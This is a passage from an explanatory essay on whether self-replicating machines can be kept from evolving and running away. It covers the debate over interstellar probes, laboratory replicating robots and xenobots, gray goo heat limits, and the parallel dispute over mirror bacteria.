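None of these measures deals with inherited changes that occur outside the blueprint. Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, points out that a robot arm with a construction error might build arms with the same error. Yudkowsky compares this to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. Error-correcting codes and checksums would miss such a fault because the blueprint is still correct, and broadcasting the instructions would not help either. Inspectors could measure each new machine against an outside standard, but if the machines made their own gauges, the gauges might inherit the fault too.

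### A ban and voluntary guidelines

Freitas and Merkle conclude that nobody should design or build a replicator that is not inherently safe, and that national and international law should prohibit doing so. They would rely on mechanical versions of the defences people already use against harmful organisms to protect against individuals or states that broke the law.

Like Ray, they point to the crops and livestock that people already manage, and add that engineered bacteria have made insulin since 1982. All of these evolve, so while the examples show that people can live with some evolving replicators, they don't show that engineers can make replicators that never evolve.

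A regulator would also find it hard to establish that a design was inherently safe. A very large computing effort might check all billion possible single-bit changes to a billion-bit specification in simulation, but there are about 5 × 10^17 possible pairs of changes, which is too many to check. The regulator would therefore have to rely on general features of the design and on estimates of probability, and lawmakers would have to specify what probability was low enough.

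The Foresight Institute, an American think tank concerned with nanotechnology, chose self-regulation. Its guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle helped draft, date from 1999–2000. They state that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment, and that copied information should be free of errors. They are less strict about evolution, which they only "discourage" within self-replicating manufacturing systems, and they discourage mutation outside sealed laboratories. They also recommend audit trails, termination dates, encrypted blueprints, and dependence on broadcasts or on an artificial fuel or "vitamin".

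The guidelines were modeled on the rules that biotechnologists had adopted for work on recombinant DNA. Companies that complied might get benefits such as cheaper insurance. Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, became the first corporate supporter in June 2000. Dyson thought the guidelines were perhaps "a bit too cautious", but noted that people could relax them later, as had happened with the DNA rules. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a review of the need for standards on self-replicating nanoscale machines. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

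A later Foresight Institute post, *Self replicating machines and risk*, argues that self-replication is a poor measure of danger. It imagines one machine that can make many things, including a second machine, but cannot copy itself. The second machine can copy itself but cannot make the first. A hostile government trying to acquire the technology would gain more from the first. This is a good objection to using self-replication as the only test, since a machine can be dangerous because of what it makes. But the risk of accidental spread still depends on whether a machine can copy itself.

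### Sagan and Newman against Tipler

The longest argument over whether engineers can prevent mutation is about space probes. In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any advanced species would build self-replicating probes that could explore or colonise the galaxy in less than 300 million years. Since nobody has seen such a probe, he concluded that no such species exists.

Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that a wise species would refuse to build self-replicating probes. According to Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), they feared that a mutation might lead probes to destroy their makers' home world, or to escape every limit on reproduction and turn the matter of the galaxy into more probes. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* summarises their view as that building such machines would be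 suicidal. Readers of *Physics Today* had raised similar worries in 1982. Science Frontiers reports that some warned that space radiation might alter a probe's programs and so its objectives.

Tipler accepted that mutation was a danger, but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and could build in restrictions so deep that an altered probe would never work. Wiley thinks a simple checksum might be enough. He points out that ordinary computer memory leaks charge and has to renew every bit thousands of times a second, yet uncorrected errors are very rare.

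Wiley also compares probes with cells. Exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, one for each star, whereas a human body undergoes about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, or 100,000 times as many. Many people never get cancer. He infers that even without good engineering, the risk of a "cancer" among the probes would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer.

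This comparison is weaker than it looks. It assumes that a self-replicating probe is no more likely than a cell to go wrong when it copies itself, although nobody has built such a probe or measured its error rate. It also ignores the difference in consequences. A cancer usually dies with its host, and the next person starts without it, but a runaway lineage of probes could continue for millions of years and keep evolving.

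Wiley also replies that very advanced probes would be at least as intelligent as people and would notice if their offspring were dangerously abnormal. He would trust intelligence to keep reproduction under control, whereas Ellery and Eiben would keep machines from learning so that their behaviour stays predictable. Tipler wrote in a letter to The New York Review of Books that people are a special kind of intelligent machine, and that one made of metal would be a person too. If so, limiting such a machine's offspring would raise moral questions that do not arise for a mining robot, and the machine might be clever enough to remove the limit.

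The probes might also simply break down. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues that copying errors always build up until the machines fail, which biologists call error catastrophe. This could happen in the illustration above. If each machine makes two copies before wearing out, and any error is fatal, the population shrinks unless more than half the copies are perfect. For a billion-bit specification, that requires fewer than about 7 errors per 10^10 bits, which is better than space systems routinely achieve. Builders therefore have a practical reason to copy accurately, apart from safety. The dangerous range is where errors are rare or mild enough for lineages to survive but common enough to supply useful variation. Better coding can keep a machine's error rate well below that range, so the paper's claim that errors always build up to failure is too strong.

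The astronomers Chyba and Hand suggested that mutants might prey on the other probes and so slow their spread. Wiley objects that predators could hardly catch prey that always moved outwards at full speed. Either way, the predators would do little to reassure people, who might share a solar system with them.

Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, finds no clear winner in the debate between Sagan and Tipler. Tipler's side has the better argument about random copying errors, which engineers know how to reduce. Sagan and Newman's worry remains serious for probes because nobody could intervene if something else went wrong. Ellery says the lunar design's error correction would suit an interstellar probe, but its safeguard of withholding supplies would not.

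### Safeguards under selection

An inherited limit on reproduction has the same weakness as an inherited off switch, because selection favours any fault that disables it. The clearest example is a generation counter that stops every normal machine from copying itself after 13 generations. If one machine's counter no longer counts down, and its offspring inherit the fault, it can have as many descendants as the whole original population after 13 more generations. The counter therefore has to work in all 1.6 million machines.

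Cancer shows how selection can get past several barriers. Ellery reports that 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours produce an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. Most other tumours lengthen their telomeres by copying from one to another, and tumours can switch to this method when treatment blocks the enzyme. Faults in the genes that repair DNA can make the mutation rate a hundred or a thousand times higher, which makes further failures more likely. This suggests that the most dangerous fault in a machine would be one in its error-correcting circuits, because it would let other faults accumulate.

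Machines would have some advantages over cells. Ellery notes that cells may multiply by default because they evolved to, which would not be true of a machine. A cancer usually needs several mutations, which can build up because the cell keeps dividing after each one. If a reliable check stopped every altered machine from reproducing, no lineage could collect a second fault. But a machine with a broken checker might let its faulty offspring reproduce, so it would be safer for people, or equipment the machines did not build, to do the checking.

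Withholding supplies cannot replace error correction. A limit on salt caps the population, because no mutation can create chlorine, but the machines would still compete for the salt. If the copies varied, selection would favour machines that got more than their share, perhaps by dismantling their neighbours. Evolution in Tierra likewise continued after the memory was full.

The harder problem may be making a machine that works without learning or evolving, because the NASA team thought it would probably need to reprogram itself. According to *The Next Evolution*, robots generally cope better with the real world if they can adapt, but replicators designed for control are likely to become practical sooner than evolving ones. On the Moon, people could do much of the adapting and send new instructions by radio within seconds, while a machine at another star would wait years for a reply.

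### When control is only partial

Ellery and Eiben also consider letting machines learn or evolve while people steer the process. Engineers could give a neural network built-in knowledge before it starts learning, or write a more detailed fitness function, the rule that scores designs during artificial evolution. A detailed fitness function has worked for designing the chassis of a planetary rover. But a population that reproduces by itself has no experimenter to score it, and Ellery and Eiben do not know how to build the scoring into a self-replicator. They consider this kind of partial control more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control.

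A safeguard that usually works is often better than none, so the claim that an unreliable safeguard is worse than none is too strong as a general rule. It makes more sense as a claim about people's decisions. Nobody sensible would release evolving machines with no means of control, but people might release them if a safeguard had worked in early tests. A replicator with a heritable fault may also pass it to thousands of descendants, so a safeguard that looked reliable in the first few generations could be useless by the time people needed it.

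The warning applies to their own design too. They say that evolutionary divergence in a growing population appears inevitable, and acknowledge that error correction may only slow evolution. Their case depends on slowing it enough that the machines finish their work before any dangerous variant spreads.

Ellery wants, among other things, to reassure the public. In Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, he says that he is not convinced runaway replication is realistic, but that people ask about it more than anything else, and he wants to show that researchers are working on it. This is reasonable, but it could help create the illusion he and Eiben warn about if confidence in the safeguards grows faster than the evidence for them. Engineers can measure a memory's error rate on Earth before launch, but they can't learn how often construction faults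 pass from parent to offspring until they have a machine that builds another.

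## The case that the danger is remote

Nobody has built a machine that gathers its own materials, makes a complete copy of itself and passes on variations. Several people who build evolving or self-copying robots therefore think runaway machines won't be a concern for a long time. Their argument about parts is good, and stronger than their argument about control. The robots they have built are the best evidence on both.

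### What robots cannot make

A robot needs motors, a processor and a battery. In 2021 Eiben pointed out that 3D printers could not make good motors or logic boards, so any robot-building system had to start with ready-made ones. In 2023 Nitschke and Eiben reported in *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution* that printers still could not produce complete working robots, except for very simple ones. To make its own processors, a population of robots would need something like a chip factory, along with the mines and chemical plants that supply it.

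Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, has worked on three of the systems described below. Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse* reports his view that runaway replication is not an issue for robots whose parts people have to build. Alan Winfield of the Autonomous Robot Evolution project made a similar point to Digital Trends in April 2021. He imagined sending a robot-building machine to another planet with a limited supply of motors, sensors and electronics. That supply would limit how many robots could be built, and the system would eventually stop working as parts failed.

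To illustrate this limit, suppose a hypothetical supply of 1,000 motors and robots that need two each. There can never be more than 500 robots at once, however fast they reproduce, and a population that starts with one robot and doubles every generation would reach that limit at its ninth doubling. If half the remaining motors fail each year and nobody replaces them, the supply will support 250 robots after one year and about one after nine years.

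Sceptics also point out that robots reproduce slowly, but this is less reassuring. If a machine took a month to copy itself without help, and every copy survived and did the same, there would be over a million machines after 20 months. Present systems grow slowly because people have to do some of the work for every robot, so the number of robots can grow no faster than the labour and parts that people provide. The sceptics' case therefore depends mainly on how much of the work people still have to do.

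### Whether builders will stay in control

Fumiya Iida, a roboticist at Cambridge, helped build a "mother" robot that assembles smaller robots. In the 2015 article *How we built a robot that can evolve*, he wrote that such robots "are still, and will always be, within our expected boundaries and control". He reasoned that engineers build technology piece by piece, by understanding why and how things work.

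That reason does not justify the word "always". Iida also praises the process for producing designs and movements that surprised his team, and engineers who leave more of the design to evolution cannot rely on understanding every piece. He says the mother's "children" are too simple to become mothers themselves, but sees no reason why this could not happen as the technology advances. His robots were easy to control largely because they could not reproduce, and he expects that to change.

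In the same interview, Winfield's colleague Matt Hale, who was building the project's robot fabricator, more cautiously predicted that a fully autonomous system for evolving robots to do a real-world task was "several decades away". Winfield expected self-replicating robots in space, but probably long after he had retired. Even so, Winfield favoured a central facility and said that the team wanted to avoid "inadvertently creating von Neumann replicators", machines that can make complete copies of themselves.

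Engineers might create self-replicating, evolving machines by accident, even though such machines are very hard to make on purpose. Shipping motors to another planet is expensive, and engineers who saved money by enabling the facility to make its own would remove the limit on parts that Winfield relied on.

### Robots that evolved but did not build their offspring

In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) evolved crawling robots in simulation. They began with 200 empty designs, which mutation gradually filled with bars, motors and artificial neurons. Designs that crawled further left more offspring, though several tens of generations usually passed before anything moved. After 300 to 600 generations, they chose some of the best designs to build. A 3D printer took 12 to 22 hours to make each of three robot bodies, and people snapped in the motors.

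Lipson and Pollack called the combination of their simulation and printer "a primitive replicating robot". That description is generous, because the printed robots built nothing and their performance had no effect on later designs. Lipson and Pollack also wrote that there were "many, many further steps before this technology could become dangerous".

Iida's group applied selection to physical robots. *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) describes the mother robot, an industrial arm that built other robots by gluing cubes together. Some cubes were plain wood, and others contained a motor, a battery and a small processor. Each robot had a genotype of one to five genes, and each gene specified how to add one cube and, if the cube had a motor, how to drive it. A camera measured how far each robot crawled, and the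 faster ones were more likely to become parents. In one run, the average speed of the best three rose from 2.8 to 6.7 centimetres per second.

This was real evolution of physical robots, with inheritance, variation and selection. But each of the five runs lasted only ten generations of ten robots, although Iida's article mentions hundreds of repetitions. People took every robot apart by hand and removed the glue from the cubes. The arm could not lift more than 550 grams, so no robot could have more than three motors. The arm itself did not evolve, and none of the 500 robots it built could have assembled another.

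The Robot Baby project in Amsterdam gave robots a larger part in their own reproduction. In *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (Jelisavcic, De Carlo and colleagues, 2017), two robots had to learn to crawl to a light before they counted as adults. They then sent their genotypes to a server, which combined them to specify the body of a third robot. This "baby" did not inherit a controller. People assembled all three robots, and each took about a day to print and assemble.

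The project stopped after this single birth. With only two adults, neither had a choice of mate, so there was no selection. Jelisavcic and colleagues described the field as very far from their long-term goal of robot colonies that evolve and work without direct human oversight.

### Machines that copied themselves but did not evolve

The best-known self-copying robot is a stack of four cubes, each about ten centimetres wide. Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues (2005), in *Self-Reproducing Machines*, built it from cubes that attach to one another with electromagnets and swivel in the middle, so the stack can bend. According to Cornell University's press release, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), the stack bends over, puts its top cube on the table, and then adds new cubes that it picks up from "feeding stations". It cannot reach over another stack of its own height, so the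 unfinished copy helps to complete itself. Copying took two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*.

The machine copied itself so quickly because people had already provided most of what it needed. Experimenters supplied the cubes, the table supplied electricity, and each cube came with its own motor and the complete program for copying. If someone had altered the parent's program, the new cubes would still have contained the original. The parent passed on the arrangement of its cubes, but no heritable variation that could lead to evolution.

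A more recent system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also operates without human control. Amira Abdel-Rahman's robots look like large inchworms and carry parts from place to place. Science News Explores reports that a computer program determines whether each robot works on a structure, builds a copy of itself or builds a bigger robot. People still have to make all the parts beforehand.

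Xenobots are made of frog cells, so they avoid the problem of making motors. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) found in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* that these swimming clusters could push loose cells into piles, which grew into new swimming clusters over about five days. The researchers then moved the offspring to another dish with more loose cells.

Brown writes in *Team builds first living robots*, a university press release, that the system normally died out after the first offspring. A program then tested billions of body shapes in simulation and suggested a C-shaped parent. Researchers built it by hand, and its line reached great-great-grandchildren. One of the researchers, Douglas Blackiston, told the engineering society IEEE EMBS that each generation of offspring was smaller than the last.

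The xenobots' improved C shape was not heritable, because C-shaped parents produced ball-shaped offspring. The offspring did not inherit their parent's genes either, since their DNA came from the loose cells that people had put in the dish. Joshua Bongard, who helped lead the work, said that pandemics, pollution and climate change worried him more than xenobots did. His view seems right, because a xenobot outside the laboratory would not find loose frog stem cells to gather. But the sceptics' argument about motors and chips does not apply to machines made of living tissue. A biological machine whose cells kept feeding and dividing would have high closure from the start.

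In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built robots that grow by absorbing parts. Their rule is that a robot may take in only energy and robot parts, and may get help only from robots made of the same components. The parts are bars that can lengthen from 28 to 43 centimetres, with a magnet at each end. Six loose bars joined up and folded into a tetrahedron, which then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick to move down a slope about two-thirds faster. In another test, the tetrahedron dropped a bar that was treated as having a flat battery and replaced it with one it had found.

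In the experiment closest to reproduction, a tetrahedron started on a raised platform. It reached down through a slot with its walking stick and lifted a flat group of six bars until their loose ends could join to form a second tetrahedron. This worked in three of ten attempts with the final version of the platform.

A person controlled the bars from a keyboard, partly by starting programmed movements. Wyder and colleagues also simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each in which the bars moved at random, and no tetrahedron formed. They argue that more runs would have produced one, so the robots could grow even if they acted randomly. But if the chance per run were above about 0.15 per cent, 2,000 runs would have been more than 95 per cent likely to produce at least one tetrahedron. The chance is therefore probably lower, which means a tetrahedron would take over 200 hours of random movement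 to form, on average.

The table compares the six main systems.

| System | What was copied | What people supplied | Inherited variation? | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed crawlers (Lipson and Pollack) | Designs in software | Simulation, printer, motors and processors | Yes, in simulation | 300–600 simulated; winners built once |
| Self-copying cubes (Zykov and colleagues) | A stack of four cubes | Finished cubes, program and electricity | No | One |
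| Mother robot (Brodbeck and colleagues) | Small robots' genotypes, with changes | Robot arm, finished cubes, glue and dismantling | Yes | Ten in each of five runs |
| Robot Baby (Jelisavcic and colleagues) | A mixture of two parents' body plans | All parts and assembly | Yes, for the body | One |
| Xenobots (Kriegman and colleagues) | Swimming clusters of cells | Frog cells, fresh dishes and the first parents | No | Usually one or two; at least four from a designed parent |
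| Self-assembling bars (Wyder and colleagues) | A tetrahedron, with another's help | Finished bars, charged batteries, a special platform and control | No | One |

The sceptics' strongest evidence is that these systems fall short of a runaway population of robots, which would have to inherit variation, build its own offspring and obtain its own parts. Nobody has yet combined even the first two. People or separate equipment built the offspring in the systems with inherited variation, and nothing heritable varied in those where machines built or helped to build others. People also supplied the motors for all the mechanical robots, from 2000 to 2024.

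Winfield distinguishes evolving robots in a kind of factory from making "smart matter" that mates and replicates without one. The European project Symbrion tried to make such matter, but in Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them*, Winfield says it had only limited success and calls the task "really tough". Symbrion's robots could join into larger "organisms" and separate again, but the organisms could not reproduce.

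### Why self-copying is a poor measure of danger

The cubes copied themselves completely, yet they were harmless. The Foresight Institute compares two imaginary desktop factories, and the one that cannot copy itself is the more dangerous. As with the cubes, the difference depends on what people supply. The more dangerous factory takes in simple chemicals such as acetylene, turns them into tiny standard blocks and assembles the blocks into products. The other can copy itself, but it starts with cartridges of ready-made blocks and only has to assemble them, which is perhaps a tenth of the work.

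The block-assembling factory could probably be built out of blocks, so it could copy itself. The chemical factory would need perhaps 100 times as much machinery to copy itself, because it would also have to make the equipment that makes the blocks.

The block-assembling factory would stop when its cartridges ran out, just as the cubes stopped when their feeding stations were empty. But the sceptics' case is only partly reassuring, because even if evolving robots are centuries away, a factory that cannot copy itself might make weapons much sooner.

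Lipson and his student Bryant Adams noted in 2003 that rabbits replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and terribly in deep space. Robots that need ready-made motors would likewise do badly on Mars but might do better in a city, where cars, toys and washing machines all contain motors. If robots could remove and reuse these motors, they could multiply without making their own. None of the robots in the table could do this, since each accepted only parts made for it. But the limit that Winfield described for another planet would be weaker on Earth.

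### Forecasts and progress

In November 2021 Eiben and colleagues predicted that the first "(semi-)autonomously reproducing and evolving robots" were likely to arrive within a decade, half of which has now passed. Hale, who worked on the same project as Eiben, said "several decades", but was describing a fully autonomous system that did useful work.

On a loose reading, the prediction has already come true. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project has built several generations of robots with an automatic fabricator while a person watched for mistakes. But the mother robot had arguably met that standard by 2015, six years before the prediction. Nothing in the table comes close to meeting a stricter reading, in which robots reproduce where they work, without direct human oversight. This is the use Eiben and colleagues go on to describe.

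Researchers have tended to be too optimistic about the shorter term. The Robot Baby team estimated that a laboratory with more printers and parts made in advance could build six robots a day. It thought 100 robots in a month was feasible, with at most about 40 alive at once in an arena of 80 square metres. Seven years later, the Autonomous Robot Evolution project reported an experiment with 20 physical robots. In April 2021 Winfield hoped to have the whole process running automatically within about a year, but the system described in 2024 still needed someone to watch it. Nitschke and Eiben's chapter reports that printers are expected to be able to make motors, processors and sensors in the coming decade, but the earlier over-optimism is a reason to doubt this.

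Artificial intelligence could speed up the development of self-replicating machines, but so far it has mostly helped with design. Better designs do not help much when the obstacle is construction, and people still had to assemble RoboBuilder's AI-designed robots by hand. AI may help more with control, since a learned program could replace the person who moved the self-assembling bars from a keyboard. Wyder and colleagues plan to develop such programs, but each bar would still contain bought motors and cost over $200 in materials.

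Automated factories could raise closure in a different way. A factory whose robots assemble more robots still depends on suppliers of chips, motors and metal. If those suppliers also automated their work, and automated mines supplied them, the whole industry might need little human labour even though no machine in it could copy itself. Companies could automate gradually to save money, without intending to build a self-replicator. The record of laboratory robots is little help in predicting how soon this might happen. Such an industry would not evolve by natural selection while people chose its designs and decided what it made, but the shortage of parts would no longer limit it.

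### Controls before the technology

People who worry about evolving robots can accept almost all of this. Eiben and colleagues acknowledge that their concerns may seem far-fetched now, but argue that researchers must deal with them long before the technology exists. If people start thinking about how to reduce the risks only when problems arise, they will probably be too late.

This argument is sound where a safeguard affects the basic design. Engineers have to decide early whether robots will build their own offspring or depend on a central facility, because the rest of the system will be built around that decision. Changing it would be hard once thousands of machines were at work, and perhaps impossible once they had begun to spread.

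Relying on robots to behave well would also take a lot of preparation. Lipson suggests teaching them values through many examples, as people teach children. The philosopher Ryan Jenkins replies that the real world will always present situations nobody has prepared for, though he does not expect self-replicating robots to take over the world soon.

Precautions can also come too early. Iida warns that reacting to every advance in robotics with undue fear could stifle research and creativity. A robot made of three glued cubes, for example, does not need a sealed laboratory. Bongard argues that researchers have a duty to learn how to control replication, and thinks xenobots are ideal for this because they are small, contained and easy to destroy. Experiments like these are useful because mistakes in them do little harm, but that will change if the machines become able to find their own parts.

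## Whether free replicators would outcompete living things

Machines that found their own parts and built their own offspring outdoors could displace plants, animals or people only if they needed the same resources and could manage on less of them.

### Competitive exclusion

According to the ecological principle of competitive exclusion, if the same resource limits two populations, the one that can persist on less of it eventually displaces the other, because it keeps growing after the resource has become too scarce for its rival.

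As an example with invented numbers, suppose plants and solar-powered machines share a field, and each new plant or machine needs a patch of open ground. Let R be the share of the field that is still open.

- Each plant produces 1.0 × R new plants a year, and half the plants die each year. Births equal deaths when R = 0.5.
- Each machine builds 0.1 × R copies a year, and 2 per cent of the machines break down each year. Copies equal breakdowns when R = 0.2.

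Plants on their own would spread until only half the field was open. If a few machines then arrived, each would build 0.05 copies a year and 2 per cent of them would break down each year, so their number would grow by about 3 per cent a year. As they took up ground, the open fraction R would fall below 0.5 and plants would die faster than they reproduced. The machines would keep spreading until only a fifth of the field was open, and the plants would die out.

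The machines win although they reproduce at a tenth of the plants' speed, because they last 25 times as long. If they lasted less than 20 years on average, instead of 50, they would break down faster than they could copy themselves, and the plants would win. Slow reproduction is therefore little protection against durable machines, although it does delay their spread, since a thousandfold increase at 3 per cent a year takes about 230 years. But durability is hard to achieve. Freitas and Merkle expect that even a good replicator would wear out or suffer damage after some number of copies.

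Real habitats are patchier than this field, and many species coexist because different things limit them. For instance, if a shortage of motors kept the machines to a tenth of the field, the plants would still cover 40 per cent of it, down from 50 per cent.

### What machines and organisms both need

The resources that replicating machines and living things would both use depend partly on what the machines are made of. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, compares the elements in rock with those in living things. Aluminium makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust but only a ten-millionth of the human body, so machines made of aluminium would get it from rock. Carbon makes up about 23 per cent of living matter but only 0.03 per cent of rock, so plants and animals would be a much richer source than rock for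 machines made of carbon.

Almost any machine living outdoors would need energy, and ordinary rock contains very little. Land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter per square metre, which holds roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy. That is at least as much energy as visible sunlight delivers to the same area in ten days. A machine that burned vegetation could therefore grow quickly for a while, but one that ran on sunlight could stay in the same place indefinitely, shading the plants beneath it.

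By Freitas's figures, living things store less than a thousandth of the sunlight that warms the Earth's surface. Machines could at first avoid competing with plants by using sunlight in deserts or on rooftops. They would compete with living things for water wherever they used it for cooling or for processing ore, but taking refined metals and semiconductors would deprive only people and their industries.

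### Gray goo

The best-known account of machines outcompeting living things is in the engineer K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler proposed building things atom by atom with microscopic machines, some of which might copy themselves. In a passage quoted by Freitas, he warned that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real plants. Tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler explained that "gray goo" need not be gray or gooey, and that the term was meant to emphasise that replicators able to destroy all life might be less inspiring than crabgrass. He thought a simple laboratory accident might be enough to release them.

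In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) regretted that fear of runaway machines had hampered rational debate about nanotechnology and distracted people from more serious issues. He and Chris Phoenix had just published a paper arguing that machines that do not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient for manufacturing. They also argued, according to the University of Toronto Magazine, that natural chemicals are too varied for a replicator to feed on everything, since a dandelion and a lion have very different chemistry.

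These are good arguments against an accident and against a machine that eats everything, but they do not rule out a replicator that someone builds on purpose, or one with a narrow diet. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from a simple replicator that lived on one uniform, energy-rich material. His example was tyre rubber and road asphalt, where vehicles would spread the machines.

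### Replication speed and waste heat

Freitas set out to calculate how fast gray goo could spread. He called the process ecophagy, meaning the large-scale consumption of living matter. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, had several concerns about Freitas's paper but thanked him for bringing hard numbers to a debate that was too often about generalities.

He assumed that the smallest replicator able to digest living matter would have about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. With nothing to slow it down, one such machine could turn the carbon in all living things into copies of itself in a little over two hours. But wind would take about a month to carry the machines around the world from one place. Releasing them in many places would shorten this. Some elements would also run short. The designs he considered contained up to 8 per cent sulphur, which is scarce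 in both living things and rock, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

Heat sets a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building each kilogram of machine would release about 100 million joules. Applied to the Earth's 5 × 10^15 kilograms of living matter, that comes to

5 × 10^15 kg × 10^8 J/kg = 5 × 10^23 J

The planet gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and a warmer surface radiates more. In Freitas's simplified model, a surface 4°C warmer radiates about 10^16 watts more than usual. If the machines released heat at that rate, consuming all living matter would take

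5 × 10^23 J / 10^16 W = 5 × 10^7 seconds

which is about 20 months. Machines that worked faster would make the Earth hotter. They could finish in about four months if the surface warmed by 19°C, or in 12 days if it reached the boiling point of water.

Freitas concluded that people would have time to respond, because fast replicators would be detectable by their heat and slower ones would take many months or years. He chose 4°C because he thought climate scientists would notice that much warming at once. They could probably detect far less warming than that, since 10^16 watts is about 20 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, and they already track imbalances of about one watt per square metre.

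The 20-month result depends heavily on the assumed 100 million joules per kilogram. Drexler calculated that molecular manufacturing might, in theory, release a thousand times less heat, which would cut the time to about 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design that efficient and doubted that early ones would be much better than natural enzymes. Living things use about 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon they capture, so Freitas's figure is plausible, but nobody has measured it for a machine.

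McCluskey (2000), replying on a mailing list, objected that the machines might release their heat in a way that did not slow them down. This weakens the argument that heat limits their speed more than the argument that it would reveal them, because satellites could still see heat released on land or in the air. Heat released into the sea might go undetected. Freitas calculated that burning all living matter would warm the oceans and land by only about 0.01°C if the heat spread evenly. He had already addressed the objection, arguing that machines feeding on foliage would heat themselves and their food first.

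There would be much less warning in another of Freitas's scenarios, in which airborne replicators build themselves from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air and run on sunlight. They might block out the Sun about two days after release. Instruments could detect a 1 per cent dimming, but complete darkness would follow only three and a half hours later. Freitas hoped that dust monitors would find the replicators earlier. Even then, detection would help only if people had defences ready, and the defences he proposed were also fleets of microscopic robots.

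He recommended continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth and an immediate international moratorium on machines that find their own materials and copy themselves. He also recommended continuing software simulations as "essential preparatory work".

### Which limits apply to large robots

A machine would have to be microscopic to copy itself in 100 seconds, drift on the wind or live on air, so robots built from motors and metal could do none of these things.

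Sunlight limits how fast solar-powered replicators of any size can grow. Freitas imagined replicators that lived on bare rock, made themselves from silicon, aluminium and iron, and turned 30 per cent of visible sunlight into useful energy. Even if they covered all the land on Earth, and needed 100 million joules to build each kilogram, they would take 2.6 years to build a mass equal to that of all living things. Solar-powered robots with the same efficiency and energy use per kilogram could grow no faster. But plants would suffer long before then, because the robots' shade would be enough to harm them.

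He also estimated that machines could remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter each year before natural regrowth failed to keep up. This estimate applies to robots that cut vegetation for fuel and move on, but not to robots that cover the ground with solar panels and stay, because nothing can regrow there.

Satellites would be unlikely to detect large robots by their effect on the climate. A million robots of 200 kilograms each, copying themselves once a month, would release about 8 gigawatts at Freitas's rate, less than a millionth of the heat in his 4°C case. However, people would notice that many robots without satellites.

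Large robots would also be easier to remove. Freitas points out that destroying a complex machine usually takes fewer resources than building one. If each robot copies itself once a month, and a worker can find and disable one robot a day, one worker for every 30 robots is enough to stop the population growing. A thousand robots would need 34 workers, and a million would need over 33,000. The advantage therefore depends on starting removal early, and it shrinks if the robots learn to hide or live where people rarely go.

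### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists are having a similar argument about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet built. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Ordinary life could not evolve into one, because it would have to reverse all its molecules at once, but scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

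In December 2024 *Science* published *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, a warning by 38 scientists (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues), some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They argued that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Most of the group had been sceptical at first. They thought the technology was at least a decade away, and concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed that they would be safe.

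Engineers have proposed a safeguard for machines, which is to make them depend on a substance that does not exist in nature. Adamala and colleagues consider the same safeguard for the bacteria and accept that it would make an escape less likely. But they warn that the bacteria might evolve out of the dependence, and that once someone had made a safe version, others could remove the safeguard comparatively easily.

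The ecological dispute is about whether mirror bacteria would reproduce faster than they died, as in the field of plants and machines. Most sugars and many other foods in nature would have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, so it would probably grow slowly. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, argue that it could still live on foods without handedness, such as glycerol, and that with so few enemies its death rate might be low enough for the population to grow. They also expect evolution to favour mirror bacteria. The bacteria would be short of food from the start, so any mutant that could use ordinary nutrients would spread, while potential predators would gain little from adapting until mirror bacteria were common. Neither writer is neutral, since Cooper signed the 2024 warning and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund.

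Critics dispute both how fast mirror organisms would reproduce and how rarely they would be killed. According to slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, an ordinary soil bacterium grows far worse on mirror-image food, and some single-celled predators filter their food from the water without regard to handedness. The slides describe the probability of a catastrophe as "likely much lower than has been argued". *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) models competition for food to estimate whether mirror organisms could invade existing ecosystems, and Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports that new modelling suggests natural cells would outcompete mirror ones.

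This is a serious objection to a mirror version of an ordinary bacterium, but the food limit could be overcome. Adamala and colleagues note that mirror bacteria could be engineered to digest common sugars, and a photosynthetic one would make its own sugars.

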